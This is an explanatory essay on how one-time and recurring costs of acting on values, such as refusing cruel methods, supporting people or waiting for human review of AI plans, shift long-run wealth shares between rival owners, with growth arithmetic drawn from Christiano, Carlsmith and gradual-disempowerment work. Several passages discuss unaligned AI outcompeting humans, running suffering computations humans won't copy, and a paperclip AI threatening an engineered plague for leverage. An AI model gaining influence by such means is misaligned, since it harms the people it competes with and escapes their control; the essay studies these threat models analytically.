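# One-time and recurring costs of acting on values, and their effect on long-run shares of wealth

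## What is a values tax, and why does the owner's share matter?

A values tax is any cost that an owner of wealth bears because of his values and that a rival without those values avoids. An egg farmer who refuses to keep hens in battery cages pays one, and so does an investor who won't hold shares in tobacco companies. People who think about the long-run effects of AI are interested in these costs because AI may change how wealth is divided. If machines come to do nearly all work, including choosing investments, people will no longer get ahead through talent and effort, and each owner's share of wealth will depend mainly on how fast his existing fortune grows. A small cost that one owner bears for centuries and another never bears might then determine who ends up with most of the wealth.

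The natural baseline is a world in which nobody pays a values tax. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, explains why shares of wealth would stay constant in that world. Everyone has AI investment advisers of about equal quality, so everyone earns the same return and every initial fortune grows at the same rate. The shares therefore stay the same even if the economy grows spectacularly, whereas a values tax changes them.

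### Two owners

Suppose two owners, who could be people, families, companies or states, have equal fortunes. Both have equally capable AI systems that do exactly what their owner intends, and both can invest in the same markets. They differ only in what they want. One, the growth maximizer, reinvests everything and accepts any means that speeds growth. The other, the burdened owner, cares about some things besides growth and gives up some wealth for them.

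This set-up borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough. Human values could still be competitive if highly capable machines worked on their behalf, and he asks whether they would be. He finds this picture alien in several ways but thinks it is worth pursuing.

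An owner may bear a values tax because he refuses to use a profitable but cruel method. Carlsmith raises the possibility that the most competitive strategy involves a good deal of suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An owner who objects to those things would then have to use the second-best strategy.

The owner may also support people who produce nothing. In a world where machines do the work, these could include everyone he cares about. They need food, space and protection, and a rival with no such dependants can put the same resources into growth. Ordinary consumption counts too, because the owner does not reinvest what he spends on living well.

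A third cost comes from waiting for human approval. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described this choice in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. Its owner can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many things the AI could have done. If the AI is perfectly obedient, he doesn't have to worry about the AI turning against him, so if he still insists on understanding the argument, it is because he wants to make the important decisions himself. The delay and the lost options are then a values tax.

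Costs that fall on both owners alike, such as the price of energy, aren't part of a values tax. Mistakes aren't either, though in practice it can be hard to tell a mistake from a values tax. An agent who values reflection spends time on it, so, as Carlsmith points out, an agent who never reflects may gain an advantage, even if he would regret his choices had he thought about them.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

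A well-known argument holds that values need not cost anything in the long run. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. We might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving human purposes. Jessica Taylor had argued for this conclusion. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much influence as the AI, and the humans together hold 99%.

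The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which gives Christiano's post its title. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the distant future, humans with equal resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that humans can decide later what to use it for, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by adopting a plan that the opponent could have used, which requires no spying. The assumption looks reasonable for most ways of gathering resources because, as Christiano puts it, an aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned one does, except that the money goes into a different bank account. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competes with a machine that wants only paperclips, and the two behave identically until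 the very end, when the utilitarian makes happiness and the machine makes paperclips.

A values tax breaks the symmetry between the AI and the 99 human groups. Suppose some cruel method raises returns, and the AI uses it but none of the human groups will. They know about the method, and their own machines would carry it out on command, but they decline because using it would defeat part of the purpose of having the resources. Each group then gathers influence less effectively than the AI does, so having 99 equal groups no longer implies that humans will get 99% of the influence.

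Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and at least two of them are values taxes. Humans are fragile and want to stay alive, and they care about much besides influence over the far future, including how they get their resources. He wrote that strong scruples about how to get resources probably do violate the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Wei Dai commented that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might be to run large numbers of computations that suffer, and that an AI might even choose such a method deliberately because humans would not copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure such a deliberate choice was possible.

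People disagree about how much this matters. Christiano guessed, without confidence, that the complications would not be quantitatively large, and concluded that the assumption is strictly false but close enough to the truth to act on. Twenty-three readers gave a probability for that conclusion in a poll attached to the post. They were much more doubtful than he was, with a median answer of 28%, but such a small, self-selected sample is weak evidence. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, leaned towards Christiano's view. He thought that if humans had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting each other, they would probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how the world would get into that position.

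### Two kinds of alignment cost

Researchers often use "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost of building an AI that does what its owner wants, compared with one that merely works well. Carlsmith distinguishes two things the term can cover. The first is the cost of getting an AI to pursue a given goal at all. For example, it may be cheaper to train an AI to maximize clicks than goodness, because clicks are easier to measure. The second is the competitive disadvantage that comes from the goal itself. If an owner's values forbid lying, cheating and stealing, an AI that follows those values perfectly may still lose to one that does these things.

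Better engineering can shrink the first cost, perhaps to nothing, but it doesn't affect the second, which is the values tax. The example of two owners with perfectly obedient machines isolates the values tax by assuming the engineering problem is solved. Carlsmith suspects that this tax is what troubles many people who would still find something frightening about a world that had solved the technical problem of alignment.

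He also distinguishes the problem from ordinary destructive competition. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both gain from an agreement, however hard it is to reach. Under a values tax, the rival has no such motive, because a growth maximizer loses nothing when the other owner refuses to use a cruel method and has no reason of its own to give that method up. The conflict is starkest when the rival values expansion for its own sake, since nothing else can persuade it to slow down.

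### Level effects and growth effects

Christiano gave one large values tax as an example of a cost that should worry us less, because it would give an AI only a one-time advantage. He wrote that if humans devote only a tenth of their resources to the long run while the AI devotes everything, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Over long periods, it matters enormously whether a cost is one-time or recurring, and economists have terms for the distinction.

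The vocabulary comes from the theory of economic growth. In *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, Robert Lucas (1988) credited the standard model of growth with drawing attention to the difference between "growth effects", which change the rate at which an economy grows along its long-run path, and "level effects", which move the path up or down without changing its slope. Robert Solow had reached the surprising conclusion in 1956 that a change in a country's savings rate has only a level effect. Lucas wrote that a thrifty society ends up richer than an impatient one but does not grow faster. He treated trade barriers the same way. If a country removes an inefficiency that had reduced its output by 5%, which he considered enormous, and the benefit arrives over ten years, growth runs about half a percentage point higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate.

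The same distinction applies to the ratio between two owners' fortunes. Suppose they start with equal wealth. If the burdened owner gives up a tenth of his wealth once and his fortune then grows as fast as his rival's, he will have nine tenths of the rival's wealth both next year and in a thousand years. This one-time loss has a level effect. If he instead loses a constant fraction of every return, a cost called drag, his wealth grows more slowly and keeps falling relative to the rival's for as long as he pays. Early on, a small drag can look much milder than a large one-time loss.

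Lucas's conclusion about saving does not apply to individual owners. In Solow's model, extra saving stops adding to growth because each further unit of capital adds less to the output of the whole economy. A single owner who earns the market's return on every unit he holds does not face this limit, so if he saves less, his wealth grows more slowly year after year.

### Richer, with a smaller share

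A drag on the growth of an owner's wealth does not necessarily make him poor. His wealth may grow without limit even as his share of the total goes to zero, so it is fair to ask why he should care about his share.

For many purposes, an owner's share of wealth doesn't matter. Suppose his wealth rises tenfold while a rival's rises a hundredfold from the same starting point. His share of their combined wealth falls from a half to one eleventh, about 9%. He can still buy ten times as much medicine, computing power or entertainment as before, because people can produce more of these things when demand rises, and the price stays close to the cost of making them.

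Land is different because nobody can make more of it when demand rises. If both owners spend the same fraction of their wealth on a fixed stock of land, the burdened owner's share falls from half to 9%, so he has less than a fifth of the land he once had even though he is ten times richer. The same is true of anything else in fixed supply that is sold to the highest bidder.

In defence, too, an arsenal's value to its owner depends on its strength relative to the forces that might attack. How much relative strength matters depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a small force can reliably hold off a large one, a small share is enough for safety. Carlsmith reports that people often tell him, with a confidence that surprises him, that war in space would favour the defender, and one commenter on his talk put the chance at perhaps 80%. If it doesn't favour the defender, a burdened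 owner with a shrinking share has to spend more and more of it on protection or rely on his rival's restraint.

Long-run shares also depend on who claims the resources that nobody owns yet. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano observed that most resources are unclaimed and that whoever moves faster gets more of them. A country ten years ahead in technology would presumably reach space first and, over the very long run, claim more of it. Christiano argued in his 2019 post that a delay of some decades hardly changes how much of space is reachable, because astronomical events take millions of millennia, but such a delay can still determine how two claimants divide that total.

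Some owners will also care about shares for moral reasons. An owner who refuses cruel methods because he objects to anyone's cruelty, not just his own, also objects to what his rival does with the rest of the world, even if his own fortune is growing.

### Would secure property be enough?

Political influence is harder to classify because people compete for it, as they do for land, and it also determines who gets to keep the land. Secure property would seem to offer the burdened owner a way out. Christiano said in the same interview that if property were really secure, individuals could simply opt out of competition over AI, because they would have some land, resources and space and could take things slowly and carefully. He was contrasting this with the actual world, where violent conflict is possible and faster technological progress brings a larger share of resources.

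Others think that the security might be achievable. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that humans could live entirely on income from what they own, even if AI systems had no use for human labour. He argues that the AI systems would own property too, and would respect human holdings because expropriating humans might disrupt capital markets. If he is right, a small share of wealth could be safe.

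Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt it in *Position*, the peer-reviewed version of a paper better known as *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economic power shapes culture and political decisions, that cultural changes in turn alter economic and political behaviour, and that these effects can reinforce one another until humans permanently lose their influence over society. Institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human participation, and that need may disappear. They write about humanity as a whole, but the link from wealth to politics applies equally to two human owners. Legislatures write property law and courts enforce it, so if political influence follows wealth, the owner with the shrinking share is protected by rules that his rival has more and more power to change.

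The historical evidence for the link between economic and political power is suggestive at best. A commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future* claims that groups which lost all their economic power but kept their political power are rare or nonexistent, and cites the European aristocracy. The comment gives only that example and doesn't count cases. It also doesn't directly apply to a burdened owner whose fortune is still growing, since he has not lost all his economic power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, rates the paper's scenarios as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This should not reassure the burdened owner much, since a rival who owns nearly all the wealth is himself a case of concentrated power.

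The form of ownership also affects how much influence the same wealth brings. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares several ways of spreading wealth among citizens and concludes that a stake in capital, or a state investment fund that votes its shares, gives people more control than a guaranteed income does. Non-voting shares give less control. So an owner with a modest share and strong legal rights could have more influence than his wealth alone suggests, at least while those rights last.

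Assadi's mechanism seems weakest when one rival owns nearly everything, which is when the burdened owner would need it most. Expropriation disrupts markets when many other owners fear that they may be next. If few other owners remain, the rival has less to lose by alarming them. Even perfectly secure title would only let the burdened owner keep what he has and develop it at any pace he likes. It would give him no claim on resources that nobody owns yet, which by Christiano's account are most resources.

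## What happens to two owners' shares when one of them pays?

A burdened owner may lose part of his fortune once, part of every return, or a fixed percentage of his wealth each year. The type of loss determines how fast his share falls and whether it ever stops falling. Governments tax capital in the same three ways. The OECD's *The case for and against individual net wealth taxes* distinguishes one-off levies on capital, taxes on the income from capital, and recurrent taxes on net wealth. The arithmetic of those taxes also applies to a values tax.

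### One-time loss and drag

Suppose both fortunes earn the same return r, compounded continuously, with each owner reinvesting his returns as soon as they arrive. A fortune of W₀ grows to W₀·e^(rt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. It is easiest to follow the odds, R, defined as the burdened owner's wealth divided by his rival's, with starting value R₀. The burdened owner's share of the total is R/(1 + R), so odds of 1 mean he has half and odds of 1/4 mean he has 20%.

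If neither owner pays a values tax, both fortunes grow by the same factor, e^(rt), so the odds (the ratio of one fortune to the other) stay at R₀.

Now let the burdened owner lose a fraction λ of his wealth once. His fortune grows at the old rate afterwards, so the growth factors still cancel:

R = (1 − λ)·R₀

Time does not appear in this formula. If the owners start equal and one loses 20% of his wealth, the odds become 0.8. His share falls to 0.8/1.8, or 44.4%, and stays there. The odds after the loss are the same whether it happens today or in a hundred years.

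Under a drag of τ, the burdened owner's wealth grows at the rate (1 − τ)r while his rival's grows at r. Dividing one by the other gives

R = R₀·e^((1−τ)rt) / e^(rt) = R₀·e^(−τrt)

The logarithm of the odds is therefore ln R₀ − τrt, which falls linearly over time. The odds shrink by the same proportion in every period of equal length, and the share approaches zero but never reaches it.

Biologists use the same formula when two strains compete, and they call the slope of the line the selection coefficient. Epidemiologists estimate it for new variants of the coronavirus by plotting the log odds of the variant over time, as *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* explains. The slope is the difference between the two strains' growth rates, and they can estimate it without knowing either rate. In a worked example from *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, a paper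 on tools for tracking the virus, a variant with an advantage of 0.1 per day rises from 10% to 90% of the two strains combined in 44 days. A 10% drag on a 5% return leaves the burdened owner with a disadvantage of only 0.005 per year, so his share would take about 880 years to fall from 90% to 10%.

The log odds of the burdened owner's share, s, fall in a straight line, but the share itself falls at the rate τr·s(1 − s). This rate is highest when the two owners have equal wealth and very small when one owner has nearly everything. Under the same drag, an owner with 99% of the wealth loses share about 25 times more slowly than an owner with half, so he could pay for a long time before he noticed much change.

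### Counting in doublings

The drag formula contains both the return and the number of years, but only their product matters. A drag does as much damage in ten years at a 50% return as in a hundred years at 5%. We can therefore drop both and measure time by how often the rival's wealth has doubled. After N doublings the rival's wealth has grown by the factor 2^N, which is the same as e^(rt), so the odds are

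R = R₀·2^(−τN)

With a 10% drag, the odds halve every ten doublings of the rival's wealth. Each doubling reduces them by about 6.7%, so the drag is equivalent to repeating a one-time loss of about 6.7% at every doubling.

The table gives the burdened owner's share if the two start with equal wealth.

| Doublings of the rival's wealth | Growth of the rival's wealth | Share with a 10% drag | Share with a 1% drag | Share after a one-time loss of 20% |
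|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 50% | 44.4% |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 20% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| 50 | about 10^15-fold | 3% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| 100 | about 10^30-fold | 0.1% | 33.3% | 44.4% |

The 10% drag soon reduces the payer's share more than the 20% one-time loss does. The odds under the drag fall to 0.8 after the rival's wealth has doubled just over three times, which makes him about nine times as rich as he was at the start. A 1% drag takes ten times as long, or about 32 doublings.

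Even a 1% drag on growth can greatly reduce an owner's share of wealth over time. Carlsmith imagines a competitor who burns up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, perhaps by 1%. An owner who wanted the galaxy for anything else would refuse to do this. Travelling 1% faster need not make wealth grow 1% faster. But if refusing reduced the owner's growth rate to 99% of the competitor's, he would fall from half of the wealth to a third after the competitor's wealth had doubled a hundred times, and to a fifth after two hundred doublings.

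Starting with a large majority delays the decline caused by a drag but doesn't prevent it. The humans in Christiano's example start with odds of 99 to 1. Devoting only a tenth of their resources to the long run acts like a one-time loss of 90%, which lowers the odds to 9.9 to 1 and their share to about 91%. A 10% drag lowers their share to the same level after 33 doublings and then keeps lowering it, to half after about 66 doublings and 9% after 100. Their share stays above 90% for the first half of the time it takes them to lose their majority.

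The share tends to zero if the drag, summed over all doublings, grows without limit, as it does for any constant drag. If the sum is finite, the share settles where a single large loss would have left it, even though the owner never stops paying. Suppose the drag is 10% for the first ten doublings, 5% for the next ten, 2.5% for the ten after that, and so on. The first ten doublings reduce the odds by a factor of 2, the next ten by the square root of 2, and each later ten by less. From an equal start, the odds approach 1/4 and the share settles at 20%.

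### How long is a doubling?

The number of years a quantity takes to double is about 69 divided by its growth rate in percent. Lucas uses this rule to show how much growth rates can differ. Income per person grew by 1.4% a year in India between 1960 and 1980 and by 7% a year in South Korea, so at those rates it doubles about every 50 years in India and every 10 in Korea. If two owners started with equal fortunes and a recurring cost lowered one owner's growth rate by a tenth, the effect on that owner's share after fifty years would depend on how fast the other fortune grew. At the Indian rate, the other fortune would double once and the paying owner's share of their combined wealth would fall from 50% to 48.3%. At the Korean rate, it would double five times and the share would fall to 41.4%.

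At a return of 5%, wealth doubles about every 14 years, so a 10% drag halves the odds every 139 years. The drag takes about 45 years to reduce an owner's relative wealth by more than a one-time loss of 20% would, and about 920 years to reduce a 99% share to half. At a return of 50%, these periods are ten times shorter, so the odds halve every 14 years and the 99% share falls to half in less than a century.

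These figures assume continuous compounding, which makes little difference at ordinary returns. If both owners earn 5% once a year and one loses a tenth of that return on the same day, the odds halve every 145 years instead of every 139.

### The yearly levy

Some costs depend on how much an owner has and are the same whether he had a good year or a bad one. Call a cost equal to a constant fraction m of wealth each year a yearly levy. It reduces the growth rate from r to r − m, and the odds become

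R = R₀·e^(−mt)

The return has dropped out of the formula. A levy of 1% halves the odds every 69 years, however fast the two fortunes grow.

If we know the return r, we can convert a levy m into a drag by dividing m by r. In the OECD chapter's example, a fortune of €10 million earns 4%, or €400,000 a year. A 1.2% tax on the wealth and a 30% tax on the income each take €120,000. If the return rises to 5%, the income tax rises to €150,000, but the wealth tax stays at €120,000, which is 24% of the return.

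A levy can therefore look much smaller than it is, since a 1% levy takes a fifth of a 5% return. The investor Paul Graham (2026) complains that politicians speak of a "mere 1%" wealth tax but would never speak of adding a mere 20% to income tax. If the levy exceeds the return, the owner's wealth shrinks, as *Taxing the wealthy* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2023) points out for investments that earn less than 2% under a 2% wealth tax. A drag below 100% can't shrink the owner's wealth, because it takes only part of what the owner has gained.

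Fast growth has the opposite effect. If wealth doubles every year, the continuous return is 69%, and a 1% levy takes only about 1.4% of it. From an equal start, a hundred doublings at a 5% return take almost 1,400 years, and a 1% levy over that time reduces the odds to about one in a million. If wealth doubles every year, a hundred doublings take a century, and the same levy leaves the burdened owner with 27% of the total. A 20% drag would reduce the odds to one in a million in both cases.

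Faster growth therefore makes a levy milder per doubling and leaves a drag unchanged. Per year, the levy stays the same and the drag gets worse. If AI speeds up growth a great deal, a levy that is minor today could become negligible, while a drag that is minor today could become decisive within a lifetime.

Investment fees are a familiar recurring cost, since funds usually charge a percentage of the assets they manage. Bogle (2014) estimated that low-cost index funds give retirement savers 65% more wealth over time than expensive, actively managed funds do. If two savers differed only in their choice of funds, the one with the expensive funds would end up with 38% of their combined wealth. Bogle founded Vanguard, which sells index funds, so he was not neutral. His estimate also includes sales commissions, which are more like one-time losses, and the lower returns on cash that the funds leave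 uninvested.

An owner can bear all three costs at once. The effects multiply, so after t years the odds are

R = R₀·(1 − λ)·e^(−(τr + m)t)

In the long run, only the exponent matters. If τ and m are both zero, the share settles at a fixed level. If either is positive and constant while growth continues, the share tends to zero.

### What the formulas assume

According to *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, the slope of biologists' version of the straight line equals the difference between the two types' growth rates if selection doesn't depend on how crowded the population is and the types don't interact. The formulas for wealth need similar conditions.

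- Both owners earn the same return before the values tax. If the burdened owner could somehow earn 5.6% where his rival earns 5%, he would fully offset a 10% drag.

- An owner's return does not depend on how much he already has. In reality it often does. The OECD chapter observes that returns tend to rise with wealth, because rich people can take more risk, buy better advice and get into funds that exclude small investors. If so, even a one-time loss could go on widening the gap, since it leaves the burdened owner with a smaller fortune and therefore a lower return.

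- Neither owner is luckier than the other. Shared luck is harmless. If returns vary from year to year but are always the same for both, the doubling rule still holds. Separate luck can hide a small drag for a long time or even reverse its effect. It also complicates the conversion between levies and drags. Van Langenhove, Lorenz and Schulz note that taxes on wealth and on capital income are equivalent at suitable rates when returns are predictable, and that random returns break the equivalence.

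- No wealth passes between the owners through gifts, taxes, theft or conquest. A small regular transfer from the rival could stop the fall, and a successful attack by either side would make the growth rates irrelevant.

- Growth never ends. Under a drag, the share tends to zero only because the number of doublings increases without limit. If growth stopped after 20 doublings, an owner who started with half and bore a 10% drag would keep 20% of the wealth from then on. An owner who paid a yearly levy would have no such protection, because he would still owe it after the returns had stopped.

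## Which value-driven costs are paid once, and which compound?

Few real costs are exactly a one-time loss, a drag or a yearly levy. An owner who supports a thousand people may spend the same amount every year or a rising amount, and an owner who insists on reviewing his AI's plans loses time instead of money. To find out whether such a cost lowers an owner's share once or keeps lowering it, we have to compare the cost with his wealth year by year.

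### Adding up the cost

Let c be what the burdened owner spends on his values in a given year and W his wealth in that year. His wealth grows at the rate r − c/W, while his rival's grows at r. The gap between the two rates is c/W, the fraction of his wealth that he gives up that year. Adding up these fractions from the start to year t gives the odds:

ln R(t) = ln R₀ − ∫₀ᵗ (c/W) ds

So the logarithm of the odds falls by the sum of the yearly fractions. As with a drag, the cost has only a level effect if this sum stays finite, and the share tends to zero if the sum grows without limit. A 1% levy adds 0.01 to the sum every year, so the sum grows without limit.

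A recurring cost can take a smaller fraction of wealth each year and the fractions can still have an infinite sum. Suppose the cost in year t is k/t of the owner's wealth, with k = 0.1, so that it takes 1% in year 10, 0.1% in year 100 and 0.01% in year 1,000. The sum grows without limit, roughly as k times the logarithm of t, so the odds fall as t^(−k). Starting from year 10, they halve by about year 10,000 and halve again by about year 10 million. If the fraction instead shrinks with the square of time, from 1% in year 10 to 0.01% in year 100, the sum is finite and the odds settle about 10% below their value in year 10.

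In the first case the share tends to zero, but so slowly that the decline hardly matters. A cost with a finite sum can do far more harm, since losing 95% of a fortune once is also a level effect.

### Fixed and growing bills

An owner has a fortune of 100 that earns 5% a year, and he must pay a fixed bill of 1 every year. In the first year the bill is 1% of his wealth, the same as a 1% levy. After a century his fortune has grown to about 11,900, and the bill is less than 0.01% of it. By then the fixed bill has cut his odds to 80% of their starting value, where they stay, while the levy would have cut them to 37%.

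The 80% is the share of his fortune left after setting aside enough capital to pay the yearly cost forever. At a 5% return, paying 1 a year requires 20 in capital. We can treat the other 80 as growing as fast as his rival's wealth, whether or not he actually separates the money. A fixed yearly cost c is therefore equivalent to a one-time loss of c/r, where r is the rate of return. Half of the effect arrives by the time the rival's wealth has doubled, which takes about 14 years.

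The same bill does more damage to a smaller fortune, amounting to a loss of 2% for an owner with 1,000 and 95% for an owner with 21. An owner with exactly 20 can just cover the bill from his return, so his wealth stays constant while his rival's grows, and his share tends to zero. An owner with 15 has to spend his capital and goes bankrupt after 28 years. A fixed cost has only a level effect if the owner starts with more than c/r, which is 20 here. Higher returns lower that threshold, and at a return of 50% it would be 2.

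If the annual cost starts at c = 1 and grows at a rate h below the return r, the capital needed to cover it forever is c/(r − h). Suppose the return is 5% and the owner starts with 100. If the cost grows by 3% a year, he needs 50, and his wealth relative to his rival's eventually settles at half its starting level. At 4% he needs all 100. He doesn't go bankrupt, but his wealth grows at only 4% while his rival's grows at 5%, so his share tends to zero. At 4.5% he goes bankrupt after about 139 years. A cost can therefore grow forever and still have only a level effect, as long as it grows more slowly than the return and the owner's starting wealth exceeds the capital needed to cover it.

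### Bills that grow with the rival's wealth

If the bill grows at the full rate r, it doubles whenever the rival's wealth doubles, and no finite fortune can cover it forever. Paying the bill for any one year, however distant, takes an investment of c today, because the investment grows as fast as the bill. A fortune of W₀ can therefore pay for W₀/c years. With a fortune of 100 and a first bill of 1, the owner goes bankrupt after 100 years, whatever the return, and his odds fall to zero in a straight line over that time.

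A bill tied to a rival's wealth is worse for the payer than a levy on his own wealth. The levy shrinks as his wealth does, so it never bankrupts him, but the bill takes a growing fraction of his wealth as he falls behind his rival.

A bill tied to the combined wealth of both owners works in nearly the same way. Suppose it takes 0.5% of the total each year and the burdened owner starts with half. His first bill is again 1% of his wealth, but he goes bankrupt after 139 years instead of 100, because his decline slows the growth of the total. If he starts with 99% of the wealth, he lasts about 920 years. His share falls slowly at first, then faster each year until he is bankrupt.

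### One delay or many

An owner may lose time as well as money. If his wealth doesn't grow for d years while his rival's grows at rate r, the ratio of his wealth to his rival's is multiplied by e^(−rd), and it stays at that level once both grow at the same rate. A one-year delay reduces the ratio by 5% at a return of 5%, and by 39% at a return of 50%.

That calculation assumes both owners earn the market's return at any given date. If growth instead comes from technology that each owner has to develop himself, an owner who pauses for d years stays d years behind on the same path. The gap in wealth then depends on the current growth rate. A one-year lag that costs him 5% today will cost 39% if growth later speeds up to 50% a year, even if he never pauses again.

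Many delays recur. Suppose wealth grows in cycles of T days, with an owner building a new generation of machines in each cycle, and the burdened owner adds a review of d days to every cycle. He takes T + d days to complete a cycle that his rival completes in T, which is a drag of d/(T + d) on his growth rate. A 30-day review lowers his growth rate by 9% if the cycle otherwise lasts 300 days and by half if it lasts 30, and would lower it by 91% if AI shortened the cycle to 3 days.

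Faster growth therefore makes a fixed bill a negligible fraction of the owner's wealth sooner, but it also makes a review of fixed length take up a larger share of each cycle.

He can sometimes turn a repeated delay into a single one by starting the next cycle while the reviewers are still examining the previous one. He then stays 30 days behind his rival instead of losing another 30 days each time. This works only if the next cycle doesn't depend on the reviewers' verdict. If they might reject the machines he is using to build the next generation, he has to wait or risk having to discard that work.

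### Safety research

The same value can often lead to either kind of cost, depending on how the owner acts on it. The table shows when common costs are paid once and when they compound, provided the owner can afford them.

| Cost | Level effect if | Growth effect if |
|---|---|---|
| Research to build a safe system | one solution keeps working | each generation needs work in proportion to its budget |
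| Keeping a fixed human population alive | the price of their upkeep is stable | the price rises as fast as total wealth |
| Living standards | people get a fixed income | their income rises with total output |
| Protecting vulnerable humans | a fixed level of defence is enough | defence keeps taking a larger fraction of his wealth than weapons take of the rival's |
| Refusing harmful methods | the method offers a limited gain | the method raises the return on all wealth |
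| Welfare for AI workers | a better design removes the problem | each worker's welfare uses up some of its output |
| Guarding against change of values | the owner copies a design he has checked | he has to check every new design |
| Moral reflection | he pauses once | he pauses in every cycle |

Only part of the cost of safety research is a values tax. Both owners pay to make their AI do what they intend, but an owner who cares about other people also pays to make sure that his AI doesn't harm them.

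*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay that draws on work at OpenAI, describes two ways the cost of safety research could develop. If someone finds a solution that works for AI of any size, the cost of finding it is paid only once. Otherwise, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of further work. The essay gives a rough guess that making InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. Most of this work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

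If that pattern holds, even work repeated for every generation has only a level effect. Suppose each model costs ten times as much as the last, while the safety work costs the same each time. Safety work that takes 10% of the first budget then takes 1% of the second and 0.1% of the third. An owner who put his whole fortune into each model would lose about 11% of his relative wealth in total.

The loss compounds, however, if the work grows with the budget. In the essay's example, AI systems do the safety research for the next generation. This research would cost 1% of the new system's budget, but a 1,000% tax on the AI systems doing it raises the total to 11%. The owner would then lose 11% with every generation and have 31% of his original relative wealth after ten. According to the essay, the 11% could also rise, because each generation's extra costs can add to those of the next.

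*Safety tax functions* separates "once-and-done" problems from "ongoing" ones. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and people can keep using them at trivial cost. In computer security, each advance in the underlying technology creates new ways to attack systems. Many problems are a mixture, requiring one large solution and then a little maintenance forever.

An ongoing problem doesn't necessarily reduce an owner's long-run growth rate. If his security bill rises by 3% a year and his wealth by 5%, he never finishes paying, but the bill lowers only the level of his wealth. *Safety tax functions* predicts that the fraction of investment required for safety will peak and later approach some long-run value. The height of the peak may determine whether people are willing to pay at all, but a temporary peak lowers an owner's share of wealth only once. If the long-run value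 is above zero, his share tends to zero, however low the peak was.

Better design can also shrink a recurring cost. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using very expensive, carefully vetted AI only for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If these tasks make up 0.1% of the total and cost 100 times the usual amount, the total bill rises by roughly 10%. If they make up 1%, it roughly doubles. In the 0.1% case, an owner whose only expense is AI work would get about 9% less work for his money, which could mean a drag of about 9%. If the number of dangerous tasks stayed fixed as his business grew, the extra cost would shrink as a share of his bill and have only a level effect.

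### Supporting and protecting people

An owner with $2 billion, earning 5% a year, would spend $50 million in the first year to support a thousand people at $50,000 each. His long-run wealth would depend on how he has promised to adjust the payments.

| Total payments after the first year | Result for the owner |
|---|---|
| Stay at $50 million | his odds fall to half their starting value and settle |
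| Rise by 1% a year | his odds fall to 37.5% of their starting value and settle |
| Rise by 3% a year | he goes bankrupt after about 80 years |
| Rise by 5% a year, as fast as his rival's wealth | he goes bankrupt after 40 years |
| Are always 2.5% of his own wealth | his odds halve every 28 years, but he never goes bankrupt |

Slow population growth could account for the 1% rise, and the same growth with living standards that improve by 2% a year could account for the 3% rise. If AI raised returns to 50%, the fixed payments would amount to a loss of only 5%, and the owner could easily afford either rise. But he would still go bankrupt after 40 years if he had promised payments that kept pace with his rival's wealth.

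A promise to keep people alive is much cheaper in the long run than a promise to give them a constant share of output, even if both cost the same in the first year. The people kept alive on a fixed income bear the difference, because they can afford less and less of anything in fixed supply that the rival also wants.

Even keeping a fixed population alive may not be a fixed cost, since people need space. If rents rise as fast as total wealth, the cost of that space does too. Buying the land helps only if the owner buys it before others expect rents to rise. Otherwise, the price will already include the increase.

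The effect of ordinary consumption depends just as much on how the owner pays for it. In Christiano's example of humans who devote a tenth of their resources to the long run, the disadvantage is one-time only if they set the tenth aside once and reinvest all of its returns. If they instead spend nine tenths of every return, they bear a 90% drag. Starting with 99% of all wealth, they would fall to half in about a century at a 5% return, by which time the AI's wealth would have doubled just over seven times. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai wasn't sure that the disadvantage would be one-time, and added that even a one-time disadvantage could lose much of the universe's potential value.

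People also need protection, and its cost depends on the attacker. Christiano gives the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips and gains leverage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans rely on. He points out that machines could be more vulnerable than humans because they depend on complex infrastructure. Protection is a fixed cost if shelters of a certain size can stop any attack. If defences have to grow with the attacking forces, the cost keeps rising, but the attacker has to pay for those forces too.

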